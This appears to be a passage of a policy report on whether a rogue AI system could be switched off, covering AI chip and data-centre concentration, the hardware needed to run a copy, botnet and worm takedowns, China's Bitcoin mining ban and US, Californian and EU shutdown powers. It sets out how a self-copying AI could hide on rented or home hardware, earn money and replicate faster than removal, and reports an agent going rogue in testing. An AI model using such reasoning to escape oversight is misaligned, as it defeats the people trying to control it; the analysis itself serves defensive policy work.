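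The chips are just as concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates, mainly from customs records, that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and about 18% is elsewhere. China's share is higher here than in the table because this estimate counts chips by where they ended up, while the table counts them by which companies own them and leaves out smuggled chips.

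The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all of their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also thinks that the five best-resourced developers of frontier models use less than half of the world's AI computing between them. Much of the rest goes to tasks like choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A government that shut down every frontier developer would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips running.

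### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The five largest by computing power are all American. Together they hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
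| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, for comparison | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has grown since, so the figure is now about 5.5%. Horinger needs 14% as much power as Colossus 2, so Huawei gets only about two-fifths as much computation from each megawatt.

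This gap matters a great deal in a race to train the best model, but much less for where a copy could hide. If a copy needs eight chips as fast as an H100, Horinger alone has enough raw computing speed to run about 10,000 copies. TechNode (2026) reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, for running models rather than training them.

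Sites this big are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the project from October 2023, when the land was cleared. Epoch AI concluded that one building was in use by August 2026 because satellite images showed its cooling fans turning, and it judged whether another was in use partly by the cars parked outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images to help verify future agreements on AI.

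The method works less well for smaller sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes sites above roughly 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and notes that smaller sites are harder to find and can add up. Eight chips at full load draw about eight kilowatts, or 1/12,500 of the 100-megawatt threshold.

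### Training takes a campus, running takes a cupboard

Training and running a model both consist of multiplying large sets of numbers, but training takes far more of it. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second. If chips reach 40% of that speed during training, eight H100s would need about 20 years to train R1. Horinger would need about 17 hours, and Colossus 2 would need a little under an hour if the work could be divided perfectly.

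So an off switch aimed at training has an easy target, because nobody will wait 20 years.

For running a finished model, the main constraint is memory. The chips have to read the weights for every fragment of text they produce, so the weights need to sit in fast memory close to the processors. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter it fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, has 141 GB of memory. Eight of them in one server have

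8 × 141 = 1,128 GB,

which holds the model and leaves 128 GB for the text it is working on. A top gaming card has 32 GB, so the same model would need at least 32 of those.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | 141 GB chips needed | 32 GB gaming cards needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 63 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 32 |
| ½ | 500 GB | 4 | 16 |

These are minimums, since each chip also needs some working memory. Storing each parameter less precisely makes the model smaller and usually a little worse. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4 (half a byte), and there is little room to go further. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. This reduces computation but not the memory needed, because the next fragment may use different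 parameters.

### Where someone could find eight chips

The simplest way to get the chips is to rent them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $17,000 a month, which a criminal group or an AI that has stolen some money could easily afford. Buying costs more, but no provider could later close the account. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, eight would have cost $272,000, and an H200 server costs somewhat more.

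MIRI's draft treaty would not prevent this, because it allows up to 16 chips at an unmonitored site, and a server with eight H200s uses only half of that. The limit is meant to stop people from training models, so a person with a suitable electricity supply could obey the treaty and still run a trillion-parameter model at home. A limit low enough to exclude such a server would require inspections of a great many universities and small businesses.

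Governments already struggle to track hundreds of thousands of chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock, equivalent to some 80,000 servers with eight H100s each. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for anything between 10% and 80%.

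Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are, or that they went to China. In another case, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, unlike an order for one server.

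The Chinese government may know who has the smuggled chips, though, and China would be one of the two leading members of the proposed treaty. Hidden chips are a problem for any government acting alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power unless providers have to check who their customers are.

Stopping the production of new AI chips would be much easier than finding existing ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The largest chip designers had already shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Developers stop using a leading chip for their biggest training runs about four years after its release, but many chips are then used for other work. An old training chip still works well for running a copy, and if its first owner sells it, it may end up somewhere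 with far less security.

### Why 32 homes make a poor data centre

Nvidia's best gaming card cost under $2,500 in August 2025, so 32 of them would cost about $80,000, much less than the server. Millions of people own gaming computers. One worry is that an AI could split itself across many of them, perhaps by hijacking them to form a botnet, a network of infected computers.

The connections between the homes make this slow. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the previous one's result. If each home holds a few layers, every fragment of text has to pass through all 32 homes before the model can start on the next. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per hop, this takes

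32 × 0.02 = 0.64 seconds per fragment,

plus the time for the calculation itself. An answer of 1,000 fragments, or about 750 words, would take 11 minutes. An agent that had to write a million fragments in the course of a long job would need more than a week. Inside a server, fast direct links connect the chips, and a hop takes millionths of a second.

People also turn their computers off. If each home is online 98% of the time, all 32 are online together only about 52% of the time. The system would therefore need spare homes holding the same layers and a way to detect quickly when a home goes offline.

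The 32 homes can each work on a different piece of text at the same time, so the group could keep 32 slow jobs going and produce about 50 fragments a second in total. That might be enough for an AI system that doesn't need quick results. But one ordinary server could probably run a single job faster. Suppose the server has no AI chips but has 1,500 GB of normal memory, which it reads at 400 GB per second, and it runs a model that uses 40 GB of its weights for each fragment. It could produce up to ten fragments a second on a single job, over six times as fast as the homes could on one job. The server also wouldn't appear on any list of AI chips.

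### Small models are improving

All this assumes that the AI has to be a trillion-parameter model. A model with 30 billion parameters barely fits on a single gaming card at one byte per parameter. Each home with such a card can then run a whole copy, so the slow links between homes no longer matter.

In its newest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% on the same test seven months earlier, when it was one of the best models. By August 2025 the best models had improved, and GPT-5 scored 85%.

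If the lag is still the same, a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run something as capable as the best models of about December 2025 to June 2026. But the lag estimate is 16 months old, and Epoch AI warns that the makers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Performance on science questions is also a poor guide to whether a model could keep itself running for weeks, work around unexpected problems and stay hidden.

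Even so, the estimate weakens the argument that scarce chips will contain a dangerous AI. If an ability first appears in a model that needs a server, and home hardware catches up a year or two later, concentrated hardware has delayed the ability's spread by that year or two. Defenders could use the time to fix software, and by the end of it they would have much stronger models than the one on the gaming card. The delay helps a lot against hacking, since people can repair the flaws a model would exploit, but it may help less against a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon.

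### Closed, leaked and downloaded models

Where the weights are stored matters as much as the number of chips. They may exist only on machines that the model's maker owns or rents, someone may have stolen a copy, or the maker may have published them for anyone to download.

| | Cutting connections | Stopping the service | Stopping the machines | Removing every copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
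| Only on its maker's servers | Possible at known sites | The maker can do it in hours | The maker or its cloud providers can do it | Possible, though hard to prove |
| Leaked | Possible for copies that investigators have found | The maker can stop its own service but not a thief's | Possible for copies that investigators have found | Only if investigators find everyone who has one |
| Open-weight and already downloaded | Possible for particular users | Each host can stop its own | Possible for particular machines | Not realistic |

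If an AI system runs only on its maker's servers, all four kinds of switching off remain available, at least if the maker cooperates. Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in June 2026, and since it had not published their weights, it could in principle have found and deleted every copy. Concentration helps the authorities most in this case, because the maker's few cloud providers could stop the machines if the maker refused. Anthropic planned to start using another site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, in June 2026, as Epoch AI notes in its sources for the site.

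*A leaked copy.* The maker can still stop its own service, but the thief can keep running the stolen copy. The thief may have good reasons to keep it secret. A foreign government does not want its rivals to have the model too, and a criminal may want to sell it. For a while there may be only one or two extra copies, and investigators who act fast might find them all, though they could never be sure they had. If the thief publishes the weights, the situation becomes the same as for an open-weight model. If the thief is the AI itself, it has every reason to make more copies quickly.

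No one can recall an open-weight model, and its maker may not know who has it. Governments could still make it harder to use, though their measures would hardly affect a person with one server and a saved copy. The big cloud companies host open-weight models for their customers, so ordering them to stop would interrupt much ordinary business use. Download sites could remove the file, which would slow new users down. Anyone running millions of copies would need a large data centre, which inspectors could find.

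Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about three months.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture-assembly instructions. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It adds that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups lower the models' scores. A gap of four to eight months seems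 a fair estimate.

At that distance, open-weight models are already useful for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from its competitor Moonshot, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. Epoch AI also tested GLM 5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A rogue AI would need this kind of skill to break into other people's machines, and no one can now withdraw the model's published weights.

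The lag also limits what an order against a closed model can achieve. If the models that Anthropic disabled in June 2026 were at the frontier, a lag of four to eight months means that anyone could expect to download an equally capable model between October 2026 and February 2027. The order would still have stopped those particular models, but if the government was worried about their capabilities rather than their behaviour, it would have delayed public access to those capabilities by only a few months.

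### Whether a model could copy itself

A person can easily copy a model, but an AI acting alone would have to get hold of its own weights, find or pay for machines, and set itself up on them. RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, tests these skills. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the success rate on such tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

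Several newer generations have replaced the models that earned those scores, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. METR's argument that a model able to do all of this might spread beyond human control therefore looks less hypothetical than it did in 2024. High scores on separate tasks still don't show that a model could complete the whole sequence, since one failed step can end a real attempt. If each of eight steps succeeds 90% of the time, all eight succeed only 43% of the time, though a program that can retry will do better.

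### What to measure

The most useful missing number is a count of the machines that can run a frontier model. Epoch AI's unit doesn't suit this count because it measures processing power, and the constraint is memory. A census would need to count servers with roughly 500 GB or more of fast memory and record who owns them, which country they are in, and whether the owner checks the identity of renters. Ordinary servers with a terabyte of normal memory would need a separate estimate. Chip makers and server assemblers have most of the sales records, but Megaspeed's missing processors show how quickly such records stop matching the hardware on site.

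Researchers also need to know how far a dangerous model can shrink. They could compress a model with a worrying ability step by step and record the smallest hardware on which it keeps that ability. If it needed at least, say, 72 chips joined by fast links, governments could plausibly register every machine that large in the world, but a register would not help if a single gaming card were enough. Epoch AI or someone else could also repeat the August 2025 estimate of the home-hardware lag with 2026 models, using private tests of long tasks that developers could not have trained for.

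A third experiment would test whether cloud providers notice an AI agent renting chips to run a model. With a provider's permission, researchers could have an agent rent eight chips under an invented name, load a harmless open-weight model and keep it running for a month while the provider's staff, who had not been told, worked as normal. If several providers caught it within a day, the 4.7 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row would seem a much less likely place for a copy to run undetected. If none did, Google's ownership of a quarter of the world's chips would hardly limit where copies could run.

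## What it took to remove software that spread itself

If an AI system copied itself onto machines that nobody tracks, someone would have to find the copies or make them harmless. Security researchers and police have been doing this with simpler software for decades. They have often cut a spreading program off from the people who controlled it, in one case within a day, but copies have usually stayed on neglected machines for years.

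### Conficker

In November 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began spreading through Windows machines whose owners had not installed a recent security update. Infected computers checked 250 web addresses a day for new instructions, and the worm's unknown author needed to register only one of them to supply those instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) describes how Microsoft, domain-name managers and researchers formed a coalition to register or block all 250 first. The author responded with a version that used 50,000 addresses a day. The coalition had less than three weeks to arrange for these to be blocked, working with organisations in more than 100 countries, and it mostly succeeded.

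Blocking the addresses did not remove the worm from people's computers. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million machines were still infected, and coalition members considered the clean-up their biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, nearly two years after the coalition formed, because the worm could spread without its author. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and at a 37% annual decline, it would take about 30 years for a million infections to fall to one.

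Several countries set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody controlled it any more. That would have been short-sighted, because a computer open to one worm is often open to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also showed signs of Conficker.

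Some infections will probably last as long as the machines do. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by an industrial security specialist, reports that companies checking old factory networks often find 10 to 70 different worms. The computers are too old to run modern security software, and production depends on them.

### One web address against WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread much faster. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, and England's health service declared a major incident at 4 pm. That evening a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic stopped the damage by registering a single web address. WannaCry shut down on any machine that could reach the address, though the researcher did not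 know this at the time.

Someone then had to keep the address working. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) describes repeated attempts in the first few days to knock it offline with floods of traffic. In an earlier case, the security company FireEye spent about two weeks holding the addresses that controlled a botnet called Srizbi. It then ran short of money, and the criminals took the botnet back.

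In the two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic counted about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to WannaCry's victims. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports that hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected a year and a half later. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* reports that almost 640,000 addresses in 194 countries contacted the kill switch in one week. Address counts give only a rough number of infected machines, because many machines can share an address and one machine can use several.

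An internet outage could have set WannaCry off again, because infected machines could no longer have reached the web address that stopped it. A government that disconnected its country to fight the ransomware might therefore have made things worse. It was also lucky that WannaCry had this kill switch at all. Kryptos Logic points out that anyone could easily have released a version without it. There is no reason to expect a rogue AI to have one.

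### Takedowns since 2021

Police have sometimes managed to delete the copies too. In January 2021 an international operation took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet of more than a million computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. In April the police used those servers to uninstall Emotet from the machines that were still connected. This is probably the closest real example of the AI "hunters" that Vermeer discusses, though it worked only because the police controlled the servers. Deleting these copies did not stop criminals from releasing Emotet again, and by November they were spreading a new version.

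Mozi, which infected routers and video recorders, survived a similar attempt. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices an update that removed it. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with around 17,000 in a 2022 study. They saw no new versions or instructions, so nobody seems to have been running the botnet.

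Individual Mozi infections don't last long. The average was about 49 hours, so to keep 12,500 devices infected, Mozi had to infect roughly

12,500 × 24 ÷ 49 ≈ 6,100 devices a day.

It persisted by continually infecting new devices. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from four to 1,014, perhaps because old, vulnerable equipment had come online.

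In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had together taken over more than three million devices. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) found that daily attack traffic from one of the botnets, Aisuru, then fell by about 66%, but it kept operating. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator of another, Kimwolf, in May. Within months, Kimwolf's developers had rebuilt it to make its control channels harder to seize, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

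Badbox came back even faster. Germany's government seized its control servers in December 2024, and by March 2025 researchers had published details of a successor, Badbox 2.0. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that defenders have since redirected the traffic of nearly three million infected devices to their own servers.

The Sality botnet had been running since 2003 when investigators cut it off on 31 August 2026. Infected machines passed instructions to each other rather than relying on a central server. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) puts its peak size at up to a million machines. By the time of the operation it had just over 15,000, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, the security company that carried it out. The operator can no longer send them anything, but malware already on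 them stays active until somebody removes it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the next stage is for a non-profit and internet providers to help find the victims and clean their machines. Conficker's history suggests that the cleanup will be slow.

*Marked for Disruption* (2021), which followed several botnets through takedowns in 2015 and 2016, found that seizing physical equipment usually had larger and longer-lasting effects than other methods. One botnet, Dridex, grew while investigators were redirecting its web addresses. Repeated pressure may also help. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes the latest round of a campaign in which police forces repeatedly target the same criminal market. Spamhaus (2026), which tracks online threats, saw the number of botnet control servers fall by 30% in the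 first half of 2026, to 14,952, but this only returned it to about the level of early 2024.

None of these operations removed every copy. A million machines were still infected with Conficker after the coalition blocked its author from sending instructions, but they did little except check for new ones.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Worms run on computers without the owners' knowledge. Bitcoin mining may be a closer comparison for an AI system, because it needs specialised machines and a lot of electricity, and it pays the people who run it. Miners' computers compete by performing enormous numbers of calculations, called hashes, and the winners receive new coins.

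China's government ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in June 2021, and worldwide mining power fell by more than a third that month. By early 2022 it had reached a new record, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2022). Much of China's mining had moved abroad. In January 2022 the United States had 37.8% of the world's mining power and Kazakhstan had 13.2%.

China had 21.1%, although mining was still illegal there. Its recorded share had been shrinking even before the ban. Forkast (2022) reports that China's recorded computing power fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion hashes) per second in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt an industry that size from nothing in a month. The Cambridge data come from mining pools, through which miners combine their work, and a miner can hide a computer's location from a pool. South China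 Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) reports that miners had probably disguised their locations until they felt safe.

However, the worldwide fall was real. Anyone can estimate total mining power, wherever the machines are, from how quickly the Bitcoin network processes transactions. So the ban did stop a great many machines, but only for a few months.

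Four years later, Bitcoin News (2025) reported an estimate by the mining company Luxor that China had 14.06% of the world's mining power, the third-largest share. Luxor's method differs from Cambridge's, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The total, 145 exahashes per second, was nearly five times the figure for September 2021. If a typical machine used 20 joules per trillion hashes, China's miners were drawing

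145,000,000 × 20 = 2.9 billion watts,

or 2.9 gigawatts. That is more than twice the computing power supply of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, and enough for about 360,000 servers with eight AI chips each.

A government is unlikely to have overlooked this much electricity use for four years, so some officials probably tolerated it. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap power and a data-centre boom in provinces such as Xinjiang, and reports signs that Beijing's attitude was softening. The episode is therefore better evidence about governments' will to enforce a ban than about their ability to find machines.

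It also shows only what happens when one country acts alone. Miners could ship their machines to Texas or Kazakhstan and keep mining legally. A worldwide ban would have left them nowhere to do that, and would probably have lowered the price of the coins that paid for their electricity.

### Where an AI system would differ

An AI system would have far fewer places to hide than Conficker did. Old factory computers and hijacked cameras can hold a worm of a few megabytes but not a large model, and the owner of an expensive AI server would probably notice unauthorized use. Copying a large model would also require moving hundreds of thousands of times as much data as copying a worm. These limits matter less as small models improve.

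The biggest difference, however, would make a capable AI system harder to stop than Conficker. Defenders made Conficker nearly harmless by separating it from the person giving it orders. A capable AI system could make its own decisions, so a copy cut off from the others, or from whoever released it, could still act without instructions. Investigators would have to stop the machines one at a time, which was the least successful part of the effort against Conficker.

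An AI might also repair its own weaknesses. Mozi still relies on security flaws from 2022 and earlier because nobody updates it. When botnets recovered from takedowns, people did the work, which took weeks or months. GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which suggests that an AI system could do some of this work itself, and faster.

So far there is little evidence of malware that does so. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that uses Grok, a commercial AI model, to help it stay on infected computers. But Grok only chooses from a list of actions that the botnet's developers wrote beforehand. The botnet depends on xAI's service for those choices, so xAI could presumably interfere by closing the accounts involved.

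An AI system without stolen hardware would have to pay for its own. Past malware has earned enough to rent eight AI chips for a long time, at the earlier estimate of $17,000 a month.

| Source of money | Amount | How long it would pay for eight chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrency stolen through Sality over eight years, at a minimum | $150,000 | 9 months |
| The same coins at their peak value, if the operator had kept them all | $1.35 million | 6½ years |
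| A fake antivirus scheme that used Conficker | $72 million | 350 years |

People ran all these schemes and collected the money, and police arrested several of those behind the antivirus scheme. The figures show that spreading software can earn this much, but not that an AI could collect and spend the money without being caught.

Removal would be harder still if people wanted to host the software. The owners of infected computers generally want malware gone once they know about it, but China's miners hid their machines from the authorities because the machines made them money. An AI system that shared its earnings with the people who ran it, or did useful work for them, could give them a similar reason to protect it. Police might then have more success going after the payments than searching for the machines.

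Even so, investigators could eliminate the system without finding every copy at once, if they removed copies faster than it made new ones. Suppose a copy on rented chips needs a month to earn enough for a second server. If cloud providers close the average account after two weeks, each copy will produce about half a new copy on average, and the number of copies will shrink. If the average account lasts two months, each copy will produce about two, and the number will grow. Mozi has stayed close to the point where the number holds steady, with each infected device infecting about one other before its own infection ends.

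## Who would give the order and what it would cost

To remove copies of an AI system faster than it makes new ones, investigators first need an order to start. Before that, someone has to notice a problem and work out that an AI is causing it. An official then needs the legal power to order a shutdown, has to accept the damage it would do, and will usually need other governments or companies to act too. Delay at any of these steps gives the system more time to spread.

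### Noticing

The staff of the company that made the model will probably be the first to know. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that an agent had gone rogue during a security test. Many companies let US agencies see new models early, but they do so under voluntary agreements, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*.

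*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a one-terabyte model about 160 times in 15 days.

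The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or someone taking its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody might not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have made developers report an escape of weights within 72 hours if it increased the risk of serious harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

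### Deciding who did it

RAND tested the next step in its *Infinite Potential* exercise. Over two months from spring 2025, it ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, with different players each time, and published the results that October. Each group played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, for two hours.

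In the first half, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

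| Suspect | Response the players favoured |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The first and third responses are incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is a form of switching off that officials could order before they had identified the attacker, although they would need to know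 which data centre to isolate.

In every run, players tried to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

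RAND's figures add up to 50 players: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely between groups, with only current or former officials in the fourth but one official and 11 analysts in the third. RAND doesn't report whether officials chose differently from analysts. Players learned in the second half that an AI was to blame, but real officials might never be sure. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would need to know than of what they would decide, particularly since the players didn't have to live with the consequences.

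### What the law lets officials order

The fastest real order so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models under an export law written for a different purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reported that the order to cut off foreign users affected everyone because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, so it was partly by accident that export law shut off access for everyone.

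Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* adds that only ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank.

An older power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which some people describe as a presidential kill switch for the internet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes its powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency". The text, in the US Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, treats radio and wire differently:

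- *Radio.* The president may close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or any other national emergency.
- *Wire.* The president may close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. This power ends at most six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner.

Under this law, whom officials blame for an attack would determine what they may do as well as what they want to do. A president who blamed China could use the power over wires. If the president instead blamed a rogue AI with no country behind it, the clearest power would be the one over radio, which could reach mobile masts and satellite ground stations but not the fibre that carries most traffic. A president might proclaim a threat of war anyway and leave the courts to decide whether an AI can pose one.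 The courts might also have to decide whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication, since its chips mostly calculate rather than carry messages.

Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the Second World War. The penalties are out of date, and a company that wilfully disobeyed would normally be fined no more than $5,000.

Under SB 1047, before training a model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

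SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a model of that size. A customer running one copy on eight rented chips would have fallen far below that threshold. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

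After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, which followed, requires developers to publish how they will respond to safety incidents but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The text uses the word "request", though Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets this as a power to require action. The Commission's AI Office may talk to the provider first but doesn't have to. Even a recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

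Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue for the smallest company covered.

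The incidents that trigger the bill include a model pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. But incidents during structured testing don't count. In the incident that preceded the bill, OpenAI's agent went rogue during a security test, so lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have covered it. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but means the order couldn't remove every copy.

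| Legal power or duty | Status in December 2026 | What it could switch off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 706, radio | In force, for any national emergency | Radio and satellite connections |
| Section 706, wire | In force, for war or threat of war | Connections over cable and fibre |
| US export controls | Used in June 2026 | A service, for foreign users |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | A service, in the EU market |
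| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing, because it requires only plans and reports |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A developer's own models, and those of large cloud customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill, not law | A large company's service |

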